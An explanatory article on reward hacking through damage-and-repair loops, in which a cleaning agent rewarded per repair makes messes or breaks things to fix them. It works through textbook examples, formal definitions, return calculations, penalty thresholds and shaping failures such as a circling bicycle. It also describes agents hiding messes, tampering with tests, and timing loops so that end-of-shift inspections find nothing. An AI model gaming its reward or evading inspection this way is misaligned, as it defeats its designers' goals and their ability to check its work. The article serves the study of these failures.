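# Reward hacking by breaking things and then repairing them

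## The cleaning robot that makes its own mess

Reward hacking is AI researchers' term for behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what the score's designer wanted. It can happen whenever a machine maximises a score that is only a proxy for the designer's goal. For example, a machine that earns points each time it cleans or fixes something can earn more by making messes to clean up or breaking things to fix.

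Russell and Norvig (1995) give an early statement of the problem in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They discuss how to judge a machine that vacuums a dirty floor. They want an outside observer to set the criterion, which they call a performance measure, because a machine that grades itself may delude itself. A plausible measure, they suggest, is the amount of dirt the machine cleans up in an eight-hour shift. But they warn in a footnote that under this measure "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score.

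Russell and Norvig also explain why a designer might choose such a measure. The designer wants to know how clean the floor is, but finding out takes a person or sensor that can inspect all of it. Weighing the dirt is easier because it needs only a set of scales. The weight is also a decent guide under ordinary conditions. If dirt comes in only on people's shoes, a fuller bag means a cleaner floor, but this connection fails once the robot itself can supply the dirt.

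The example is different in later editions. In *Intelligent Agents* as it appears in the third edition (2010), it has moved from the footnote into the main text, and the agent no longer fetches dirt from outside. It cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor, cleans it up again, and so on. The agent was called "clever" in 1995 and is now called "rational". The change matters because the book defines a rational agent as one that selects whatever action it expects to maximise its performance measure. By that definition, an agent that can raise its score by dumping dirt is working correctly when it does so.

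In the third edition, Russell and Norvig drop the remark about weighing dirt and instead suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each time step. They add a general rule that designers should measure what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. The rule is good advice, but somebody has to observe every square at every step, and Russell and Norvig had originally suggested weighing the dirt because this was difficult.

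The dumping example began as a note to a sentence about a vacuum cleaner going windsurfing at the weekend. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021) keeps it almost word for word but changes the surrounding text. The example now follows a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that the purpose people put into a machine should be the purpose they really desire, and it precedes the "King Midas problem", the danger of putting in the wrong purpose. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had already used Midas, the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice to make the point that you get what you ask for, not what you want. The textbook then proposes that designers may need to build agents that start out uncertain about the true performance measure and learn more about it over time.

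In the research literature on AI safety, the idea appears as a single sentence in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which illustrates its survey of accident risks with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for cleaning messes, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". Just before that, the paper describes a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and might simply close its eyes. Like the textbook's vacuum cleaner, both examples are thought experiments, so they show what a reward permits but not how often a real system would learn to exploit it.

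Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to pressures that many designers share, not just to individual carelessness. A robot sees only part of the office, so its designers often have to settle for a partial or imperfect measure of the result. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a metric stops being a good metric once people use it as a target. For example, a robot's bleach consumption may track how much cleaning it does, until the designer rewards consumption and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Similarly, the amount of dirt in the robot's bag may track cleaning until the designer rewards it and the robot makes messes to collect more dirt.

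### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most of the technical work on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. It need not be aware, and Russell and Norvig allow that even a clock could count. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do to change it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move on".

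At each step the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number and may be zero or negative. What the agent tries to maximise is usually the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. Lowering γ makes the agent less patient, and with γ close to 0 it gives little weight to anything beyond the next reward.

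The *proxy reward* is the score the agent receives. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anything measures it. In the 1995 footnote, the proxy reward is the weight of dirt and the true objective is a clean floor. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a solution that formally maximises the designer's objective function but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent. That is, the agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that serves the true objective badly.

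Words like "clever" and "intentionally" can mislead here. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever has brought a higher return, and the designer's intentions affect that process only through the reward. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about an agent that finds a bug in its reward, since to the agent the bug is just how the environment works. An agent could learn to spill dirt this way without anything like a plan to cheat.

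### The textbook's vacuum world

Russell and Norvig's chapter ends with exercises in which students build a simulated vacuum cleaner on a grid of squares. The agent can go forward, turn left or right, suck up dirt and turn itself off. It gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses one point per action, and loses 1,000 if it turns itself off away from home. On its face, this is the kind of measure the footnote warns against.

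Programs for this world survive. The code collection aimacode's *aima-lisp* carries a note that it was the book's original code base in 1995 and is no longer up to date. The scoring rule is in the file *The Vacuum World*, and it differs slightly from the exercise. The program counts the pieces of dirt now inside the agent's body, which serves as its bag:

score = 100 × (pieces of dirt in the bag) − (steps so far) − (1,000 if the agent is away from home)

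In this program, rewarding the agent for dirt vacuumed up is equivalent to rewarding it for dirt in the bag, because dirt never leaves the bag. The legal actions are suck, forward, turn and shut off. The underlying grid world, *grid-env.lisp*, also has grab and release, but the vacuum world substitutes its own list, and the simulator in Debian's *basic-env.lisp* (2002) carries out only actions on that list. The agent can't fetch dirt from outside either, because walls fill every square along the edge. The program scatters dirt once, before the run begins, with a one-in-four chance for each free square. The default eight-by-eight grid has 35 free squares, so it starts with just under nine pieces of dirt on average, and no action can add more.

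If a programmer added an action that emptied dirt from the bag back onto the floor, counting the bag's contents would prevent the trick as the later editions describe it. The simulator recalculates the score from the current state at every step and overwrites the old one, so dropping a piece of dirt would lower the score by 100 points and sucking it up again would restore them. Over the two steps, the agent would lose two points, the same as if it had stood still.

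The printed book instead describes a running total. Its pseudo-code uses the old scores to calculate the new ones, and Russell and Norvig explain that for a vacuum cleaner the score would keep track of how much dirt the agent has cleaned up so far. This total does not fall when dirt goes back on the floor, so the agent can earn points for the same dirt twice. A course version of the task, Linköping University's *TDDC17 Artificial Intelligence*, also updates the score after each action, adding 100 points whenever the agent sucks up dirt. It would have the same weakness if the agent could also dump dirt.

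Scoring the dirt in the bag would not stop the agent in the 1995 footnote, because each piece it brought in from outdoors would add 100 points, just as a piece from the carpet would. Dumping and re-cleaning exploits a measure that counts the same dirt more than once, while fetching exploits any measure that ignores where the dirt came from. With a real vacuum cleaner, somebody must also empty the bag. If the score drops to zero at that point, the agent loses credit for dirt it properly collected. If the owner instead adds up the weights of successive bags, the score is a running total again, and an agent that can get at the rubbish can collect the same dirt again for more points.

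Restoring only the grid world's release action would not let the agent empty its bag, because release drops only an object in the agent's hand, and sucking puts dirt straight into the bag. Restoring grab as well would let the agent pick up a piece of dirt and put it down again. But in Norvig's *grid agent*, a file of helper functions for these worlds, the routine that places objects never removes them from their old container. The released dirt would lie on the floor and still count as being in the bag. Picking it up again would earn nothing extra, since the bag lists each object only once, but the agent would keep full credit for a floor it had made dirty again.

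The list of actions, then, is mostly what prevents the trick in this small world. The scoring rule alone would block one version and allow the other. The designer of a physical robot can't rely on such a list, because a machine that can push a brush across a room can also knock over a flowerpot.

### One object, three actions

Studying the trick requires an action that makes things dirty, which the vacuum world lacks. The smallest example has one object, which is either clean or dirty, and an agent that can dirty it, clean it, or wait. The table shows the state that follows each action.

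| Present state | Dirty it | Clean it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dirty | clean | clean |
| Dirty | dirty | clean | dirty |

Every action takes one step, always works and carries no penalty. Nobody else touches the object and no dust settles on it, so only the agent can make it dirty. Cleaning restores the object completely, which is a generous assumption, since a mended vase is seldom as good as an unbroken one. The discount factor is 0.9. Any departures from these assumptions will need to be stated. The starting state also matters, especially for proposals that penalise an agent for changing the world.

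The true objective is to keep the object clean for as many steps as possible. At first, the proxy reward is 1 point each time the agent turns the object from dirty to clean, and nothing otherwise. This is an *event reward*, which the agent earns for the act of cleaning, regardless of how the object became dirty or how long it stays clean.

The agent can take three actions in each of two states, so it has nine possible policies if it always does the same thing in the same state. The two that matter most both clean the object when it is dirty. When the object is clean, one waits and the other makes it dirty.

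## What counts as causing damage in order to repair it

Of the two policies that clean the object whenever it is dirty, the one that also dirties it is plainly at fault. This is easy to see because nothing else happens in that small world. In a real office, a robot may knock things over by accident, take things apart for good reasons or tidy up after other people. A useful definition has to separate all of these from breaking something for the sake of the repair. An agent is in a damage-and-repair loop when five conditions hold:

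1. The agent causes damage, or allows damage that it could have prevented.
2. The agent repairs some or all of that damage.
3. The repair raises the proxy reward.
4. The agent would not have caused or allowed the damage if the repair had earned nothing.
5. By the true objective, the result is no better than if the damage had never happened.

Damage includes dirt and disorder, and one round is enough.

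The definition has to specify who caused the damage. Otherwise it would also cover honest cleaners. Someone paid to wipe up a stranger's spilled coffee, for example, leaves the floor no cleaner than it was before the spill.

The agent must also do the repairing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, describes a case in which the game does it instead. The designers of a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields, some of which regenerate. Instead of finishing off these enemies, the agents learned to repeatedly let the shields recover and then damage them again. They were rewarded for the damage, whereas in a damage-and-repair loop the agent is rewarded for the repair. Both reward schemes have the same weakness, which is that they reward one half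 of a cycle without penalising the other.

The requirement that the repair earns reward is not redundant, because an agent may keep causing damage in order to repair it after the reward has stopped. Suppose a robot learned to dirty and clean a floor while cleaning earned points. If its owner stops the points without retraining it, the robot may carry on as before. Changing the reward formula won't help unless the owner also retrains the robot.

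Finally, damage and repair can leave something better than it was. A decorator who sands the old paint off a door and repaints it for a fee has damaged the door, repaired it and done both for the money. But the customer ends up with a better door, so the last condition isn't met.

### Damage as a means and damage as a by-product

The fourth condition distinguishes the loop from damage that is only a side effect. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. Now suppose that mopping up the water also earns a point. The robot breaks the vase, mops the floor and collects the point, leaving the room no better than before. But it would have taken the same path without the point, so the damage is a side effect of its route.

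*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this difference. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

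In the running example, dirtying a clean object earns nothing in itself, but it lets the agent earn a point by cleaning the object. If the object were certain to become dirty while the agent waited, waiting would be just as good, because the agent could still clean the object at the next step and collect the point. In the vase example, the robot would keep to the short route even if the vase were certain to fall on a longer one, because the fall would not make that route any shorter.

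Agents can also act for several reasons at once. Suppose the detour around the vase costs 2 points and mopping earns 1. Ward and colleagues refine their test for such cases, and under the refined version the robot does intend to break the vase, because the mopping point is part of what makes the short route better. But the robot would still break the vase without the payment, because the short route would still be better by 2 points. The fourth condition excludes this case because it covers only damage that would stop if the payment stopped, which can be checked by experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly recommends that researchers who report reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

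There is a case for calling the dirt a side effect. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, describes side effects as "effects unrelated to their main objectives". Dirtying a clean object fits that description from the designer's point of view, because the task does not call for it and the reward has no term for it. A penalty on all changes to the room would also apply to the dirt, regardless of why the agent made it.

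One argument against calling the dirt a side effect is that the agent needs it to earn its reward, so it is related to the objective the agent pursues. The distinction also affects the remedy. Amodei and colleagues trace side effects to indifference, because a reward for moving a box gives the robot no reason to spare the vase in its path. A penalty slightly larger than the reward lost by taking a detour would be enough to change its route. A penalty for dirtying has to exceed the reward for cleaning, so a designer who raises that reward must raise the penalty as well. The damage differs too, since the vase stays broken after the box arrives, while a robot that repeatedly dirties and cleans a floor may leave it exactly as clean as it was at the start.

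The name fairly describes the change in the room but is misleading about why it happened. Amodei and colleagues separate the two, discussing the vase under side effects and the robot that creates work under reward hacking.

### Hidden messes and altered scores

A robot can also score well by hiding a mess. In one of the environments that Leike and colleagues built, an agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered. If it steps onto a certain square, which represents putting a bucket over its head, every plant looks watered to it, but the plants still dry out. This is not a damage-and-repair loop, because the agent repairs nothing.

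The two tricks are easy to confuse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists both as ways to exploit a reward for not seeing messes, but creating messes would not increase that reward. Seeing a new mess would lower the robot's score, and cleaning it up would at best restore the earlier score.

An agent might instead alter the reward signal itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that change the reward program's source code or output. In the running example, tampering would mean adding points to the counter without touching the object. The loop is a form of gaming, because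 every point comes from a real cleaning and the sensor and counter both work correctly.

The boat race, also from Leike and colleagues, is a closer example. The boat should sail clockwise around a track and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in that direction. It can collect the same reward by moving back and forth on one tile. If lost progress counts as damage, the boat meets all five conditions.

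### Hard cases

**Moving furniture.** A robot that pushes a sofa aside, vacuums underneath and pushes the sofa back has disturbed a room and then restored it. If the robot earns points only for the dirt it removes, it gets nothing for putting the sofa back, and the floor ends up cleaner. If it earned points for each piece of furniture it put back, it might start moving sofas that had clean floor beneath them, and those moves would meet all five conditions.

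Damage can be a means to an end without being suspect. A cook breaks eggs to make an omelette, but nobody repairs the eggs, and the customer would rather have the omelette than whole eggs.

**Testing a system.** Engineers may switch off a working server to check that a backup takes over. Suppose an automated tester earns points for each server it brings back. Its tests may meet the first four conditions, but whether they meet the last depends on what the engineers could expect to learn from them beforehand, since a test that finds no fault may still have been worth running. The thousandth identical test of an unchanged system would probably reveal little new, and if the tester runs it only for the points, it is in a damage-and-repair loop.

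Suppose a maintenance robot detects a dripping joint. It earns 1 point for tightening the joint and 10 for replacing a burst pipe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 10 points are worth more than 1 point now if the pipe bursts and the robot replaces it within 21 steps. (They are worth 1.09 after 21 steps and 0.98 after 22.) If the robot waits in order to earn the larger reward, it has allowed the burst, although it did not cause the drip. The last condition should therefore compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had tightened the joint promptly, since it could not have prevented the drip. A robot that leaves the drip because it is busy with a worse leak allows the same damage for a different reason.

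An agent rewarded for cleaning doesn't have to make a mess itself if other people can make it. It can prop a door open and wait for people to walk in with muddy shoes. A robot that opens the door to air the room performs the same action, so you couldn't tell the two apart from a log of their movements. The difference is whether the robot would still open the door if cleaning earned no reward.

### Hackable rewards

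The five conditions describe a particular behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look instead at whether two reward functions can disagree about which of two policies is better. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

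$J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each policy is a choice of rooms to clean, and each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and has a true value of 2. The proxy and true reward are a hackable pair because they rank these two policies in opposite orders.

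If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. It omits only one room, so cleaning more rooms can at worst tie with cleaning fewer in proxy reward. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values may or may not be hackable. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen but has a true value of only 2.5.

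To apply the definition to the running example, let the true reward be 1 for each step that ends with the object clean. The proxy is still 1 for each cleaning, and the object starts clean. The nine policies then have three possible results:

| When the object is clean | When it is dirty | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or clean it | Any action | 0 | 10 |
| Dirty it | Wait or dirty it | 0 | 0 |
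| Dirty it | Clean it | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The loop scores on every second step, so its return is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. Switching to it from a policy that leaves the object clean raises the proxy return from 0 to 4.74 and lowers the true return from 10 to 4.74. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, and the loop is the only way to hack it among these nine policies.

Hackability is much broader than damage and repair, since the robot in the three-room house never makes anything dirty. It also becomes almost unavoidable once policies can include chance. Under the proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide on the attic scores 0.5 on average, with a true value of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The proxy and the true reward now rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the pair that was unhackable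 becomes hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. They also prove that less trivial unhackable pairs always exist for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict because it treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts excellent behaviour that the proxy scores badly. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking.

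### Later definitions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, narrow the definition by adding a *base policy*, such as ordinary human behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow among human drivers. Self-driving cars trained to raise it learned to block motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

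Applying this definition to the running example requires some dirt that the agent did not make. Suppose that dust dirties a clean object between steps one time in four, and that the base policy is a person who cleans a dirty object half the time and never dirties a clean one. Under this policy, 80% of steps end with the object clean in the long run, and cleaning events have a correlation of 0.25 with the true reward, so the event reward qualifies as a proxy. The loop of dirtying and cleaning is reward hacking because it ends only about 57% of steps with the object clean, which is less than under the base policy.

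Now suppose the person cleans a dirty object only one time in ten. The object is then clean at the end of about 31% of steps, and the same loop counts as an improvement. It still meets the five conditions for a damage-and-repair loop, because those conditions compare the result with what would have happened without the agent's damage.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking at the level of a single step, as a case where the proxy reward for an action in a given state is far above the true reward. No step in the running example fits this definition. Cleaning a dirty object earns 1 under both rewards, and dirtying a clean one earns 0 under both. The rewards differ only for waiting beside a clean object, which earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The paper measures a policy's misalignment by the average size of this gap, which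 is 0 for the loop of dirtying and cleaning and 1 for the policy that keeps the object clean. If the true reward were instead 0 for a clean step and −1 for a dirty one, the two results would swap, although the ranking of the policies by true return would stay the same. Comparing rewards step by step is therefore unreliable when the fault lies in the sequence of actions.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and calls anything below that level detrimental. If the object starts clean, it stays clean without the agent, for a true return of 10, so the loop's 4.74 is detrimental. If the object starts dirty, it stays dirty, for a return of 0, so the loop's 5.26 counts as beneficial, although cleaning the object once and leaving it alone would have achieved 10.

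Researchers can also define reward hacking by the act, regardless of the result. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does this for a model under a policy against tampering with tests. If the model modifies the tests, the episode counts as reward hacking even if the final answer is correct. Such a rule is easier to apply than the fifth condition, because an auditor needs only a record of what the agent did. A rule against dirtying the object would catch the loop in the running example, but it would miss the robot that props the door open and waits.

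## Why payment for each repair makes damage profitable

An agent has a reason to enter a damage-and-repair loop when four premises hold:

1. The agent earns a reward every time it makes a repair, even if it has repaired the same thing before.
2. Causing the damage costs the agent less than the repair earns.
3. The agent can both cause the damage and repair it.
4. The agent maximises its return.

An agent that maximizes its reward will break something and repair it if doing so brings a net gain, and it will keep doing so because the reward for repairs never runs out. The net gain has to account for the agent's time. A robot that spends a minute making a mess can't spend that minute cleaning up someone else's, and in a filthy building the lost cleaning time may outweigh the other drawbacks of making the mess.

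The repair only has to be good enough to trigger the reward. A robot that can't mend a vase can still sweep up the pieces, and if it gets a point for sweeping, it can gain points by breaking vases until none are left.

### The return from an endless loop

In the running example, with 1 point for each cleaning, the loop from a clean start returns 4.74, against 0 for leaving the object alone. The payments come at every second step, so each counts for γ² = 0.81 of the one before, which gives the sum a short form:

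$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{1-0.81} \approx 4.74$$

No policy can beat this from a clean start, because every paid cleaning needs a step of dirtying before it.

If the object starts dirty, the first reward comes one step sooner and the loop's return is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. An agent that cleans the object once and then waits, as the designer intended, gets a return of 1. So 81% of the loop's return comes from cleaning up dirt that the agent put there.

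A program can learn this policy without calculating returns in advance. Suppose it estimates the return from each action in each state, starting every estimate at zero, and acts at random while it learns. The first time it cleans a dirty object, it receives a point and raises its estimate for cleaning. The next time it happens to dirty a clean object, it raises its estimate for dirtying too, towards 0.9 times the value it now gives a dirty object. Random actions earn it a point about once every six steps, so it learns this quickly. Once the estimates settle, they are 4.74 for dirtying a clean object and 4.26 for waiting beside it, because waiting delays the loop by one step.

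### What the damage has to cost

So far both actions have been free. Let dirtying the object cost c points and cleaning it cost k, on top of the 1 point that cleaning earns. Starting from a clean object, one round of the loop costs c now and brings in 1 − k a step later, which is worth γ(1 − k) − c at the start. The agent can repeat the round every two steps, so the whole loop returns

$$\frac{\gamma(1-k) - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

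The bottom of the fraction is always positive, which leaves the top to settle the matter. The loop pays when

$$c < \gamma(1-k)$$

The condition is the same if the object starts dirty, because the agent cleans it first either way and then faces the same choice as if the object had started clean.

A charge for making things dirty discourages the loop without discouraging honest cleaning. If dirtying is free, the loop is profitable whenever k, the cost of cleaning, is less than 1, which is exactly when honest cleaning is profitable. A designer who raises k, say by charging for electricity or detergent, therefore can't make the loop unprofitable without making the job itself unprofitable. A flat charge for every step doesn't help either if the agent also pays it while waiting, because it falls equally on the loop and on leaving the object alone.

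A small charge of that kind does surprisingly little. With γ at 0.9 and free cleaning, the break-even penalty is 0.9:

| Penalty for dirtying | Return from the loop, clean start | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | loops |
| 0.1 | 4.21 | loops |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | loops |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | loops |
| 0.9 | 0 | either is as good |
| 1 | −0.53 | leaves the object clean |

An agent that faces a penalty of 0.8 dirties the object just as often as one that faces no penalty. Its score is lower, but its behaviour doesn't improve until the penalty reaches 0.9, when the loop stops. A designer who tries a penalty of 0.1, sees no change and tries 0.2 could easily conclude that penalties don't work.

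The penalty also has to be applied reliably. If the owner notices only one mess in ten, the agent loses an average of a tenth of the penalty per mess, so the penalty must be 9 points to have the same average effect as a 0.9-point penalty for every mess. Messes that the agent causes indirectly, such as mud that comes in through a door it has propped open, may never lead to a penalty.

Making the agent impatient is a poor substitute. Without a penalty, the loop is profitable at any discount factor γ above 0. With a penalty of 0.1 and free cleaning, γ would have to be 0.1 or lower to stop the loop, and an agent that impatient would be useless for any job longer than a step or two. Delay between the damage and the repair matters more, and rewarding repairs is safer in this respect when damage takes a long time to become repairable. If the agent can't make the repair until n steps after the damage,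 the loop is profitable when c < γⁿ(1 − k). With γ = 0.9 and free cleaning, a penalty of 0.5 fails to stop the loop when the wait is six steps (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but stops it when the wait is seven (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

### Short episodes and limits on payment

Researchers often train agents in *episodes*, runs of fixed length after which the world resets. Shorter episodes leave less time for looping. From a clean start, the loop returns about 3.09 in ten steps, 1.63 in four and 0.9 in two. In one step it returns nothing, because the agent can make the mess but has no time to clean it.

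Shortening the shift removes the incentive only if the shift becomes a single step, because breaking something and repairing it takes two. The break-even condition applies to each round separately, so an agent with two steps left faces the same choice as one with two thousand. A shorter shift reduces the number of rounds the agent can fit in, but not the profit on each.

A fixed end can also hide the behaviour from the owner. If dirtying the object carries even a small penalty, an agent that maximises its return won't do it at the last step, because it would have no time left to clean the object and collect the reward. An inspector who checks at the end of the shift therefore finds the object clean every time.

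The designer could instead limit the number of rewards per episode. With a limit of one, the agent can still get a return of 0.9 by dirtying a clean object and then cleaning it. A limit equal to the number of objects that were dirty at the start is better, because the agent then earns no reward in a clean room, but somebody has to count those objects before the agent starts. This limit also fails when some dirt is harder to remove. Suppose a room has one stubborn stain, which carries a penalty of 0.8 to scrub out, and a clean table that the agent can dirty and wipe without penalty. The limit is then one reward. Removing the stain returns 0.2 and dirtying and wiping the table returns 0.9, so the agent chooses the table and leaves the stain.

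### A room that gets dirty by itself

Real rooms don't wait for a robot to make them dirty. Suppose that between steps dust settles on a clean object with probability p. An agent that waits may get its next job for nothing, so dirtying the object gains it something only in the remaining cases, and the condition for the loop to pay becomes

$$c < \gamma(1-p)(1-k)$$

If dust arrives one time in four and nothing is deducted for cleaning, the break-even penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.675. The designer can therefore use a smaller penalty, but without one the agent still gains by dirtying the object. With no penalty and a clean start, an honest agent that cleans up only after the dust has a return of 2.25, while one that dirties the object whenever it finds it clean has a return of 5.37.

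The incentive to cause damage disappears when there is always something else to clean. In a room with many objects, people and dust might leave at least one dirty at every step. An agent that only cleans then earns a point per step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it spent a step making another mess, it would lose that step's point and gain nothing later, because it already has something to clean at every step. This agent satisfies the premises about payment, ability and maximising, and still behaves well.

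The agent behaves well only until it runs out of existing messes to clean. In a room with three dirty objects and no dust, it cleans all three in the first three steps, as an honest cleaner would, then makes its first mess at the fourth. A test in a dirty room, or one that ends when the room is clean, would not distinguish this agent from an honest cleaner. A faster robot is also more prone to the problem than a slow one in the same office, because it runs out of existing messes sooner.

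The game Clean Up, which researchers use to study cooperation, resembles the dusty room. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a version in which agents earn rewards by harvesting apples, and how fast the apples grow back depends on how polluted a river is. Pollution builds up over time, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clear it. The work adds a small positive reward for cleaning the river, to study the agents' emergent social behaviour. This is an event reward, but it is fairly safe while the river keeps getting polluted without the agents' help. Even an agent that could pollute the river would have to weigh the small reward for cleaning it against the apples it would lose.

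### Agents that repeat a rewarded step

Only experiments can show whether real learning systems come close enough to maximising their return to find such loops. The classic cases come from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding small rewards for steps on the way to a goal. Parr (2024) explains it in the lecture slides *Shaping* with the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. If the owner waits for the whole performance before giving a treat, the dog may never get one, so the owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and so on. The owner can change the rules from day to day as the dog improves, but a program usually trains under one fixed rule, so it can keep collecting the reward for an early step without reaching the goal.

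In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiment, the agent earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of this experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

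On a circle of radius 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and loses the same distance during the other half. If the agent is rewarded for getting closer and not penalised for falling back, every lap earns the reward for 60 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ends where it began. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes the agent as "distracted" by the added reward. In Parr's version, the added reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal is risky. Klassen quotes the people who ran the experiment, so that account is the better guide.

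Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Every step before the last loses 1 point, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each of those steps in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. Later rewards aren't discounted in this example, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 points at the goal. The fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus. This fix comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to added rewards that lack this form, and prove that added rewards with this form leave the best policy unchanged.

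Behboudian and colleagues propose instead letting the extra reward guide the agent early in training, then reducing its influence to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned the best policy even when the extra reward encouraged the wrong behavior. This would work for a cleaning robot only if it had another reward to learn from, such as one for a clean floor, after the reward for the act of cleaning had faded out.

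Parr's slides give a second example, a soccer robot whose real task is to score goals. Its designers add a reward for getting the ball. The agent then "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. Parr's fix is to make the added rewards sum to zero around any cycle that brings the agent back to where it started, at least when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The slides give no numbers and no source for the story, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle example.

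*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) shows another way to guard against the problem. Andre and Teller bred a team of soccer programs by repeated selection and recombination, and they too gave credit for getting near the ball and kicking it. But they limited the kicking score to between 0 and 1, then divided it by 100. Goals and wins counted for far more, and each item on their list outweighed all the lesser items combined. Once a team had learned to score, they report, the other factors had no appreciable effect. The team won one game, lost one and drew one at the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. A limit like theirs prevents repeated touches from earning as much as a goal, although it wouldn't stop a player from touching the ball until the kicking score reached the limit.

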